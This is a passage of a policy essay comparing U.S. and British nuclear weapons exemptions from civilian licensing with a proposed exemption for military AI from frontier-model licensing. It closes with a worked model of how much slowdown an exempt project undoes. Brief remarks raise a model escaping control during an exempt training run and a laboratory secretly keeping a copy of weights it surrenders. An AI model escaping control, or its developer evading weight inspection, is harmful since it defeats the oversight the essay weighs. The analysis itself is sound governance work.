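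The N Reactor at Hanford, which ran from 1963, made plutonium for weapons, and from 1966 its steam also drove a public utility's generators. It had no NRC licence and no containment building of the kind that American power companies had to provide. Like the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, it used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the core. After the accident, the Department of Energy called in outside reviewers. It shut the reactor down for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it.

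By the 1980s, ordinary environmental law had begun to apply to nuclear weapons plants. In 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee held that the Department of Energy's Y-12 weapons plant had to obey the general law on hazardous waste. On 6 June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the Rocky Flats plant, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Rocky Flats stopped making plutonium pits in 1989 and never resumed. The United States has made them only in small numbers since.

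The Energy Department estimates the remaining cost of cleaning up its nuclear sites at more than $500 billion. Hanford alone costs nearly $3 billion a year, according to Cary (2026), in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*. The EPA and Washington State regulate the Hanford clean-up and hold the department to legally binding deadlines, so it is under firmer outside control than production ever was. But the department's own oversight staff at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 federal employees in the 2025 fiscal year.

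Not all of this damage is due to the missing licence. The Army's Manhattan Project built the oldest plants during the Second World War, before modern environmental rules existed, and private chemical companies of that period also poisoned rivers and soil. A licence did not guarantee safety either, since part of a reactor core melted in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a licensed power station in Pennsylvania. But power companies had to change or close their plants as the rules tightened, while the weapons plants could keep running until a crisis made the department act, as N Reactor did for more than twenty years.

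### A board that recommends

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body of five members with a technical staff. By the Board's account, the weapons complex had by then run for nearly half a century with no independent outside oversight. The Board reviews safety at the Energy Department's defence sites and sends the Secretary of Energy formal recommendations. It cannot issue or refuse a licence, and it has no authority over the Navy's reactor programme. The department does not have to follow the Board's recommendations, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor*, but the secretary must answer them publicly.

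A public answer matters in a system that used to keep its safety problems secret, but vacancies on the Board can end it without anyone abolishing the Board or amending its statute. The Board needs three members for a quorum, and a resignation in early 2025 left it with two. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that Patricia Lee was the only member by late October 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless the government filled some seats.

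The Board has also had trouble obtaining information. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the Board's chair wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026 about oversight of the department's nuclear site in Nevada. The chair complained that the Board could not get unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases.

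The Board can still report on accidents, as it did after a fire at Savannah River in October 2026. Workers were extracting a rare type of plutonium from old reactor targets when filter residue caught fire inside a sealed safety box. The extinguisher failed to put the fire out, and it burned for 45 minutes. Some emergency responders lacked the badge markings they needed to get through security. Tests found no contamination on the workers. The Board noted in its report, described in La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*, that the crew had previously done the job only with far smaller quantities. The Board learned of the larger quantity after the fire, whereas an NRC licence for such work normally limits how much material the holder may have and requires the holder to apply before exceeding that limit.

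### The attempt to bring in outside regulators

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that the department would seek outside regulation of worker safety. Two years later she set up an advisory committee on nuclear safety, which concluded that officials had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999) reports that the committee cited contaminated sites and their huge clean-up costs as "clear evidence" that self-regulation had failed. In a letter to the Safety Board's chairman, Grumbly (1996), then the department's acting under secretary, summarised the remedy, which was for outside agencies to regulate essentially all aspects of safety at the department's nuclear sites and for Congress to give the job to existing agencies instead of creating a new one.

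A Department of Energy working group agreed in 1996 that outside regulation could improve safety and remove the department's conflict of interest. The next secretary, Federico Peña, was more cautious, and in 1997 arranged a pilot in which the NRC would simulate regulation of selected sites without any legal power over them. The plan was to cover six to ten sites in two years, but the agencies completed three: the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge, and a basin for used reactor fuel at Savannah River (NRC, 1999).

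None of the three facilities in the Department of Energy's pilot of outside regulation was a defence facility. GAO's 1998 audit, *Department of Energy*, objected that the pilot included no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated buildings, the kinds of facility that had prompted the calls for outside regulation. The NRC expected that regulating Berkeley would take about a fifth of one employee's time each year. Defence and clean-up programmes funded 80% of the department's roughly 3,500 nuclear facilities, so the pilot tested outside regulation where it was easiest.

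Even there, the NRC and the Energy Department disagreed about the results. The NRC found that none of the sites needed major rebuilding and thought it could license Berkeley and Oak Ridge immediately. It estimated that the change would cost about $2 million. The Energy Department estimated $7 million to $23 million, and possibly up to $75 million more at Berkeley if the NRC applied its rules strictly.

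Jones, who worked for the GAO, traced the $75 million to a 1992 report on dismantling two disused particle accelerators. The laboratory had always planned to dismantle them, and its staff had given the department its latest estimate, which was about half that sum. The NRC had told the department that it would probably grant a waiver. The department also counted $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge that the NRC had said it would probably not require.

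The pilot ended early in 1999. Bill Richardson, secretary since 1998, told a Senate subcommittee in February that the department would not propose legislation. He wrote that much of what the department had expected to gain had not appeared, that costs and difficulties seemed to outweigh the benefits, and that the money would do more good elsewhere. He also cited open questions about licensing and how far the department could upgrade old buildings.

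Those were real open questions, but the GAO's work makes the cost argument look weak. The evidence on benefits was mixed. The NRC found no serious hazards, which supports Richardson's case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, also took part in the pilot. It found 75 violations at Oak Ridge, classed 54 of them as serious, and would have fined the laboratory $75,000.

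The NRC did not press hard either. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, its chairman, Dicus (1999), told Congress that the agency could do the job but was not seeking it, and would need more money because its staff was at a twenty-year low. She said the NRC could license the department, its contractor or both, depending on the site, and had precedents for each. This flexibility is useful for the test case, where the department and the contractor could each claim that the other was the developer. Congress could have overruled Richardson, but it passed no law, and most of the complex remained under the department's supervision.

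Outside regulation might also do less today than it would have in 1999, because the NRC is now less independent. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, the first such dismissal in its history, and over 400 staff have left since he took office, according to Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*. At a meeting in Idaho, an Energy Department lawyer told officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". The department is also easing radiation limits for its own workers, and the NRC is considering similar changes for private plants, according to Undark's *The Nuclear Safety Protections in Federal Crosshairs* (2026). An AI licensing office inside the Commerce Department would start with less protection from the president than the NRC has.

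### Britain's licensed bomb factory

Britain did what the American committee recommended, at least for its warhead factories. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires operators of nuclear sites to hold a licence, but this requirement does not bind the Crown. For decades the Ministry of Defence ran its Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston without a licence. In 1993 the ministry handed management of the site to a private contractor. In April 1997 the civil nuclear inspectorate, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licensed Aldermaston and the neighbouring warhead assembly plant at Burghfield.

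The licence has much the same conditions as a power station's. The operator must write a safety case for each activity, and the inspectors, who need security clearances, can withhold consent for a new facility or order an operation to stop. In 2012 they served a formal notice after the operator found corroded steelwork in a building used to make uranium components. In 2018 a court fined the operator £1 million in a case the inspectors brought over an electrical accident. The inspectors do not judge the design of the warhead or whether Britain should have it.

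The establishment maintained the Trident warheads throughout, and in 2020 the government confirmed that it would replace them with a new type. The ministry took the operating company back into public ownership in 2021, and the licences stayed in place. A new assembly building at Burghfield was more than six years late by 2020, but Britain's National Audit Office put much of the blame on the ministry and its contractors for starting construction before the design was ready.

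Aldermaston shows that outside inspectors can work inside a secret weapons programme. This should reassure people who want AI licensing for testing and safeguards. It offers much less to people who want a slowdown, because the inspectors assess whether each step is safe and have no mandate to consider whether the programme should go ahead.

Britain's civil nuclear licensing also does not cover sites run by the Crown. A private company that refits nuclear submarines at Devonport dockyard has a civil licence. A regulator inside the Ministry of Defence oversees the Navy's own submarine base at Faslane, in Scotland, which has no civil licence.

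### Submarine fuel and international inspection

International nuclear rules also exempt some military work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspections apply to nuclear material in "peaceful" activities. The treaty does not forbid submarine reactors, which are military but are not bombs, so the nuclear material in them can be exempt from inspection.

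Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, once it has made an arrangement with the agency. The country must tell the agency the amount and type of material and promise not to use it in a weapon. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency cannot approve or refuse the military activity, and the country need not disclose secrets about it.

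No country had used paragraph 14 for a submarine when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in 2021. Under the plan, Australia will buy American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new type with Britain. American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Outside specialists estimate that each reactor needs hundreds of kilograms of it, while the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb.

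James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in 2021 that the precedent was dangerous because a country that wanted a bomb could withdraw uranium from inspection for a submarine it never finished, and point to Australia as justification. The three governments reply that Australia will receive the reactors as sealed units that last for the submarine's whole life, and that it will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. Removing the uranium would require cutting open a submarine, which Australia's allies would notice. These safeguards are strong, but they depend on Australia buying its fuel from others. Brazil, which has also been negotiating with the IAEA, plans to fuel its submarine with uranium it enriches itself, so inspectors would have a harder job there.

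Paragraph 14 is still stricter than most of the AI exemptions described earlier, because the state has to declare the nuclear material it takes out and bring it back under inspection afterwards. An AI law could require the same of an exempt project. The project would have to make its declaration before training, when the authority could still count the planned operations. The return would be harder to police than it is for uranium, which can't be copied, so inspectors can check the state's records against the material. A laboratory can hand in a model's weights and secretly keep a copy.

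### How far the comparison with AI reaches

The institutions are closely alike, because in the test case the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would again make the Energy Department owner, customer and inspector. The department had decent rules for its nuclear plants, and Dicus told Congress that its requirements, when followed, generally gave protection comparable to the NRC's. The failures came where nobody outside the department could enforce those rules.

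The comparison with AI breaks down because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The US government owned all of this material in the early decades, and private companies could not own any until 1964. Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act still makes it unlawful for anyone to make a nuclear weapon outside the programme that section 91 authorises (U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* has the current text). The nuclear exemption therefore covered work that companies were not free to do.

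Frontier AI is mostly developed by private companies, so an exemption for military AI would cover work that they already do and would like to do sooner. No power company could have avoided its licence by claiming that its reactor was for making weapons, but an AI developer could plausibly describe a general-purpose model as a defence project. The nearest nuclear equivalent is N Reactor, whose steam ran a utility's generators, but that mix of military and civilian use was an exception among reactors and would be normal for AI.

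The comparison also understates how quickly any harm from an exempt AI project could happen. Contamination at Hanford built up over decades and mostly stayed in the region, which gave reporters, judges and Congress time to respond, and the government can still clean up much of it. The training run in the test case would last three months, and a board that reported on it afterwards could do little about a model that had already escaped control. Someone who doubts that models can escape in any dangerous way will draw the opposite conclusion, and could argue that the country accepted self-regulation for the sake of its defence even though plutonium is a proven hazard.

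The United States stopped producing plutonium partly for safety reasons, at Savannah River's reactors as well as at N Reactor, but by then it also had enough. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years and can be reused from old warheads in new ones, and in 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium". The end of production is weak evidence that an exempt AI project would slow down on its own, because an official would probably not say the country had more than enough AI capability while a rival state was still training larger models.

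## When civilian work slowed and state work was excepted

The record of the weapons plants is mostly about safety, but supporters of a slowdown need to know whether exempt work keeps its pace when a rule holds back other work. Four American episodes offer some evidence, involving power reactors, nuclear tests, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and the small reactors that private companies have built since 2025 without a civilian licence. In every case other forces also sped up or slowed down the work, so the counts alone are misleading.

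### Power reactors and naval reactors

Power companies needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to build a reactor, but the Atomic Energy Act exempted the military, including the Navy. After granting a group of construction permits in 1978, the NRC approved no new power reactors until February 2012, when it licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. From 1979 through 2011, the Navy commissioned more than 80 nuclear-powered submarines and eight aircraft carriers with two reactors each, about 100 reactors in all.

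Licensing and the Navy's exemption from it do not seem to explain why the power companies stopped ordering reactors while the Navy carried on. The companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only 13 in the next four years together. They then ordered none for decades, and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Nearly all of the fall came before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 and the stricter rules that followed it, while the NRC was still granting permits.

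Slower growth in demand explains a lot of the slowdown. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, so companies planned for it to double every decade. After the oil crisis of 1973 it grew less than half as fast, and companies cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. Reactors also cost far more than expected. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, studied 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 and found that they cost on average about three times the original estimate, before interest. Interest rates then rose to record levels around 1980, which added especially to the cost of reactors because they took so long to build.

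Some companies abandoned reactors they had permission to build. The owners of the Marble Hill plant in Indiana had a construction permit and had spent about $2.5 billion when they gave up in 1984. Something similar happened after 2012. By 2018 the NRC had licensed 14 new reactors under a simplified procedure, but only the two at Vogtle have been finished, and they cost more than $30 billion, over twice the first estimate. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, stopped work in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. By then natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity had hardly grown for a decade.

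Licensing did add to the cost. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licences for almost a year and ordered changes to half-built plants while their owners went on paying interest. It also began to require emergency plans for the surrounding area. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to help plan an evacuation around the new Shoreham plant, which cost more than $5 billion and closed without ever selling power commercially. Because stricter rules caused part of the rise in costs, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of regulation from those of rising costs. Regulation seems to have delayed plants already under construction and made them more expensive, and it may have discouraged later orders, but it seems to explain little of the drop in orders between 1973 and 1975.

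Civilian nuclear power also slowed less than the gap in approvals suggests. Regulators issued no new permits from 1979 to 1990, but companies kept finishing plants under old ones. The number of operating reactors rose from about 70 to 112 over that period, and their output more than doubled.

Navy shipbuilding also followed demand. Congress paid for ships to match the Soviet fleet, and when the Soviet Union collapsed, the Navy cut its planned class of Seawolf submarines from 29 to three. The exemption did not change. The Navy has invited the NRC and its advisory committee to review new reactor designs, but it does not have to follow their advice.

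The exempt work did little to replace the power stations that companies did not build. A submarine reactor is small, its design is secret, it usually runs on highly enriched uranium, and it is not meant to produce cheap electricity. But the Navy's submarine Nautilus put to sea on nuclear power in January 1955, almost three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor that Navy engineers had adapted from their own designs. For a slowdown, the question is when anyone first reaches a capability, so the early history of naval reactors matters more than the count of 100.

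### Very small explosions during a moratorium

President Dwight Eisenhower suspended American nuclear tests on 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop as well. The Soviets carried out two more tests in November and then stopped. The Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official record of American detonations, lists 77 tests for 1958 and none for 1959 or 1960.

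Those zeros leave out a series of experiments at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Thorn and Westervelt (1987) describe their origins in *Hydronuclear Experiments*. Newer American weapons kept their conventional explosive close to their fissile material, so designers had to make sure that an accident that set off the explosive would not also cause a nuclear blast. In June 1959 two Los Alamos weapon designers reported that some weapons in service, or about to enter it, might not meet this standard. Four types were in doubt, and the military halted some production. Normally the designers would have settled the matter with a nuclear test.

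In August the laboratory proposed hydronuclear experiments instead. In these experiments, conventional explosive compresses a device that is usually shaped like the weapon but holds much too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion in the ordinary sense. The team would begin with an amount that could not react at all and add a little each time, stopping below an agreed release of energy. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted to be sure that the president knew the full implications. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Eisenhower that no experiment would release more energy than a pound of high explosive. In late December Eisenhower announced that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, without explaining what they were. Two days later Bradbury learned that the president had approved the hydronuclear experiments and that they were "not a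 nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments starting in January 1960, at first in shafts 50 to 100 feet deep, and the Livermore laboratory did fewer in Nevada. Most released energy equivalent to a hundredth of a pound of TNT or less. The largest, in June 1961, released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound, compared with roughly 30 million pounds for the Hiroshima bomb.

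The experiments helped safety by showing that one weapon needed a different design. By luck, the laboratory had tested that design at full power before the moratorium, so engineers could modify the weapons in service. In 1966 an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in a weapon of this kind went off, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear blast. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the modification a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely.

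The experiments did almost nothing for new designs, because the most advanced weapons of the time relied on boosting, in which a little hydrogen gas fuses and strengthens the explosion. Boosting begins only after a large nuclear reaction is under way. Los Alamos also worked out a safer design for a second weapon but could not find out how powerful it would be until full tests resumed. Much of the laboratory's testing expertise moved to other work within the first year. The moratorium therefore slowed weapons development, and the exception offset little of that slowdown.

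Thorn and Westervelt, who worked at Los Alamos, concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it stops testing. That view gives them a reason to stress how little the exception was worth, but the tiny energy releases and the physics of boosting support their assessment.

The exception held partly because the laboratory could measure McCone's limit of one pound, and nobody could pass off a test of a new bomb as an experiment below it. Outsiders, though, could not check that the limit was kept. Few people beyond Los Alamos noticed the programme until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, mentioned it in a memoir in 1976. Soon afterwards, when President Jimmy Carter's officials prepared for talks on a complete test ban, they decided that the exception should allow experiments of up to 100 pounds, or 250 times the largest that Los Alamos had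 done. Most of the officials arguing about this did not know the history of the exception.

The moratorium ended because the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing on 1 September 1961, not because of the exception. The United States followed two weeks later.

### The treaty that allowed underground tests

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground explosions remained legal, with no limit on size or number, as long as they did not spread radioactive debris across a border.

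The table compares the six years before 1963 with the six years after. The American figures come from the Energy Department's list and leave out joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures come from the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Period | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–62, including the moratorium | 215 | 188 |
| 1963 | 43 | 0 |
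| 1964–69 | 275 | 94 |
| All years from 1964 to each country's last test | 683 | 494 |

The United States tested 28% more often under the treaty than before it in these periods, even though the earlier one includes 1962, when it conducted 96 tests. Its busiest year after the treaty was 1968, with 56. Soviet testing fell by half, partly because the 138 tests conducted in 1961 and 1962 inflate the baseline. Some of the fall may reflect a real slowdown, since the Soviet Union had almost no experience of testing underground when the treaty took effect and had to build up the skill. Its count reached 31 in 1978.

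The exception helped to get the treaty through the Senate. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country keep up an aggressive underground programme, and President John F. Kennedy promised senators that it would. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The high number of American tests after 1963 was therefore partly a result of terms that the treaty's supporters had accepted. The arms race was the other main cause. In the late 1960s the laboratories were designing smaller warheads so that one missile could carry several, and they would probably have tested heavily under any rule that let them.

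The treaty was a success for public health. Every American test since June 1963 has been underground, and far less fallout reached the public. France and China, which did not sign, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Underground tests were more awkward and expensive to prepare, and the largest weapons were hard to test that way, so the treaty may have slowed work on them. For most other designs, the weapons laboratories could learn what they needed underground.

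By contrast, the American moratorium of October 1992 allowed no nuclear explosions for weapons development, however small. Los Alamos and the other laboratories have relied on computer simulation and on subcritical experiments, which never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association's tally, last reviewed in October 2025, shows no American test after September 1992. This record is weaker evidence for a rule that allows no explosions than it looks, because the Cold War had just ended, the military wanted few new warheads, and the laboratories could learn from more than a thousand earlier tests.

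### The pause on gain-of-function research

In virology, gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes to learn which mutations could start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. In 2014 a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to anthrax, renewed concern about such research.

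On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that federal agencies would not fund new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily transmitted among them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause applied only to federal funding, so a laboratory with private or foreign funding could continue. An exception allowed the head of the funding agency to let a project proceed if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

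The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, halted 21 projects. During the three-year pause it made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, and the other 11 stayed on hold. The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals.

The two grounds for an exception appeared in one phrase, and the NIH does not seem to have published how many projects relied on each. The available information suggests that the excepted work was for public health. The MERS projects, for instance, mainly involved mice. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers adapt the virus to them, or breed mice that can catch it, to test drugs and vaccines. The pause covered work that made the virus more harmful to mammals, including mice. The NIH allowed the MERS work to resume in December 2014, two months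 after the pause began.

No exception on national security grounds is publicly known. This is limited evidence that none was made, because the 21 projects were openly funded medical research. The NIH's count would not include an exception that a defence or intelligence agency had made for a classified project.

Nearly half of the projects, 10 out of 21, were excepted, but much of that work was not what had alarmed people in the first place. The pause's broad wording had covered some fairly ordinary research, which the exception allowed to resume. The experiments at the centre of the argument remained paused, at least as far as American funding was concerned, until the Department of Health and Human Services cleared the Dutch and Wisconsin flu teams to resume in 2018, about four years after the pause began.

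Some work went ahead without an exception because officials decided that the pause did not cover it. In 2016 NIH staff told EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, that its plan to combine parts of bat coronaviruses appeared to fall under the pause. The group replied that the viruses it meant to use had not been shown to infect people. NIH then allowed the work, on condition that the group stop and report if a new virus grew much faster than the original. The project would not appear on a list of exceptions. Similarly, an AI developer could avoid needing a licence by persuading officials that its training run fell below the compute threshold, and nobody would record that as an exemption.

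Other factors also slowed the field. Some young researchers moved to other subjects while their funding was uncertain, and universities had become more cautious after the accidents. Twenty-one projects are too few to measure how much of the delay each factor caused.

### Private reactors without a civilian licence

In the recent reactor programmes, President Donald Trump widened the exception for state work, and no new rule slowed civilian work. In Executive Order 14301, signed in May 2025, he told the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of having each reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department used its own authority under the Atomic Energy Act, so the builders would not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

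In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from ten companies: Aalo Atomics, Antares Nuclear, Atomic Alchemy, Deep Fission, Last Energy, Natura Resources, Oklo, Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy and Valar Atomics. Nuclear News' *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025) reports that the companies had to use their own money and sites, and that seven of the ten were already in contact with the NRC about licensing a design. The new route gave those seven an alternative to the NRC process they had already begun.

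A company must sign an agreement with the department, get approval for a safety design, then for preliminary and final safety analyses, and pass a check that the plant is ready to start. These steps resemble those of a civilian licence, except that the department also has a political deadline to meet and has promised to help the applicants succeed.

Calling such a reactor the government's own work is a stretch. The Atomic Energy Act exempts facilities that a contractor runs for the department's account, but these companies pay for everything and intend to sell the design afterwards. The department answers that the programme is for research and does not show whether a reactor is commercially suitable, which is still for the NRC to decide.

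By late November 2026, five reactors in the department's pilot programmes had reached criticality. Two other new designs, one belonging to Los Alamos and the other a small version of a Westinghouse reactor, had done so at a government test centre in Nevada, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). The table lists the five pilot reactors and the two privately built reactors that were closest to criticality.

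| Company and reactor | Site | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical on 4 June; since taken apart to make way for a successor |
| Valar, Ward 250 | Utah | Critical on 18 June |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical on 30 June |
| Aalo, Aalo-X | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical on 4 July |
| Oklo, Groves | Near Lockhart, Texas | Critical on 5 August; cleared for unrestricted operation in November |
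| Radiant, Kaleidos | Idaho National Laboratory | In the final readiness check |
| Last Energy, pilot plant | Texas A&M University's RELLIS campus | Safety analysis approved in October; awaiting the readiness check |

Deployable Energy joined through a successor programme in April 2026 and was not among the original ten companies. Deep Fission, which wants to put its reactor a mile underground, had its safety design approved by August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

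The Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that four reactors had reached criticality, beating the president's goal of three. Taken literally, though, the goal was for reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's met that condition by the deadline. The other three were at Idaho National Laboratory. Criticality is also an early stage. Aalo's reactor, for example, reached it at zero power, producing almost no heat. Valar went further and used its reactor to run a single Nvidia chip on 1 July, according to *The Race to Criticality* in the newsletter genathekernel (2026). None of the reactors was selling electricity by late November.

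Still, the exempt route was fast. By its own account, Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. Kairos Power, which chose the civilian route, got an NRC construction permit for a test reactor in Tennessee in December 2023 and was still building in June 2026. The Kairos reactor is much larger than the zero-power reactors in Idaho, so the comparison favors the exempt route, but a difference of years is hard to explain by size alone.

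Other causes also contributed in the same months. Owners of AI data centres wanted new sources of electricity, and investors put billions of dollars into reactor companies. The Energy Department helped several of these companies get fuel, which is scarce for the newer designs. Aalo had arranged its Idaho site with the department in December 2024, before the executive order. A presidential deadline also makes officials focus in a way that a change of regulator alone might not.

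The NRC rejected an Oklo application for a power plant in 2022. Four years later the Energy Department authorised an Oklo reactor in Texas, but that is a test machine for making medical and industrial isotopes. The case is better evidence that a company will use whichever route is open than that the department approves what the NRC turned down.

The Army, rather than the NRC, regulates the reactors in its Janus programme. In August 2026 it picked five companies and a first base for each: Antares at Fort Bragg, BWXT at Fort Campbell, General Atomics at Fort Hood, Radiant at Fort Benning and Westinghouse at Fort Drum. The agreements are worth up to $2.2 billion in total, and the Army eventually expects more than 20 reactors. At least one must be running by 30 September 2028, but officials say not all five companies will meet that date, according to MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites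 for Janus Program*. By late 2026 the programme had produced contracts and site visits but no reactors. A separate military prototype, Project Pele, is due to finish construction in 2027.

The companies will own and run the Janus reactors and sell the power to the Army. An Army official described the first one as fully commercial. The military exemption, which in the 1950s covered machines that the government owned and used for war, here covers a business selling a product that civilians also want to buy. That makes Janus a much closer parallel to a contractor that trains one AI model for both the Pentagon and other customers.

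Exempt work is also about to count towards a civilian licence. On 23 November the NRC issued guidance for faster reviews of designs that the Energy Department or the military has already authorised, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). A company can build first under the exception and apply to the civilian regulator later with test results. This may be sensible engineering, since reviewers can learn more from a working reactor than from drawings, but the regulator no longer decides whether the first reactor gets built.

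### Patterns, and the limits of four cases

The size of the exception mattered more than whether there was one. The moratorium's limit of one pound of explosive energy kept its slowdown mostly intact, but the 1963 treaty set no limit on underground tests, and the Americans tested more than before. The gain-of-function pause was an intermediate case because officials could exempt any project but judged them one at a time and kept the most disputed ones on hold.

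The people who decided on exceptions usually wanted the work done. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Eisenhower to approve its own laboratory's experiments, the NIH judged projects it was funding, and the Energy Department authorises reactors it is under orders to produce. Such a body can still refuse, as the NIH did, but the NIH had been embarrassed by accidents in government laboratories and was not racing a rival power.

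Exempt work undid a slowdown only where it produced the same thing as the restricted work. By testing underground, weapon designers learned much of what they would have learned above ground, but a submarine reactor was no use to a power company. The current reactor programmes resemble the tests, because the builders plan to sell versions of the same reactors to civilians.

These cases don't support a general rate, such as the share of a slowdown that an exemption usually undoes, because the available counts are of reactors commissioned, bombs exploded and grants put on hold, which can't be meaningfully averaged. None of the cases shows what would have happened without the exception, and in at least two of them, the power reactors and the 1963 treaty, demand probably mattered more than the rule.

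The selection of cases is a further problem. Each case was included because it combines a restriction with a known exception, so the sample leaves out rules that had no exceptions. One of these is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which allowed no offensive programmes, though the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge one. Including it would make exceptions look less important and cheating more important. The sample also leaves out exempt programmes that are still secret. The Los Alamos experiments stayed secret for 16 years, so a researcher who studied the moratorium in 1970 would have found no exceptions.

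All four cases are American, and three are nuclear. The reactor programmes of 2025 and 2026 are the only case in which private companies are doing most of the work with their own money, as they do in AI, and that case is about eighteen months old.

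## How much of a slowdown would survive

The calculation below uses round numbers to illustrate what the surviving slowdown depends on. It is not a forecast, and it cannot provide the general rate that the historical cases lack.

### A worked example

Suppose a law stops all licensed work on frontier models on a single day. Without the law, the computation in the largest training run would have grown by a factor g every year. One exempt project carries on, and on that day it can put a share s of the frontier's computation into a training run. If the project also grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it can use s × g^t times as much computation as today's frontier. It catches up with today's frontier when that product equals 1, which gives:

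delay in years = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The project then follows the path the companies would have taken, always the same number of years late.

Let g be 5, the top of the range Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for the yearly growth of frontier training runs. The table shows how long an exempt project would take to reach five times today's frontier, a level the companies would have reached after one year.

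| Project's share at the start | Project's yearly growth | Years to reach five times today's frontier | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (several companies' clusters pooled) | Fivefold | 0.6 | None; 0.4 years early |
| 1 (a leading company working under a defence contract) | Fivefold | 1.0 | None |
| 0.5 | Fivefold | 1.4 | 0.4 years |
| 0.1 | Fivefold | 2.4 | 1.4 years |
| 0.01 | Fivefold | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
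| 0.1 | Twofold | 5.6 | 4.6 years |

How fast a project's computation grows matters more than its starting share. A project with a hundredth of the frontier's computation is fifty times smaller than one with half, but it reaches the same level only about two and a half years later. A project that only doubles its computation each year, roughly the pace of the best public machines, keeps falling further behind. It would need eight years to reach the level that the companies would have reached in two.

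The calculation assumes that licensing stops companies completely, but many rules would only delay them. If licensing delays them by six months, they reach each level six months late, and the slowdown that survives is the shorter of their delay and the exempt project's. An exempt project with a tenth of the frontier's computation would not reduce the slowdown, because the companies would still reach each level first. A project with half would cut it from six months to about five, and a pooled project would eliminate it. The same exemption therefore reduces the slowdown from a strict rule more than from a mild one.

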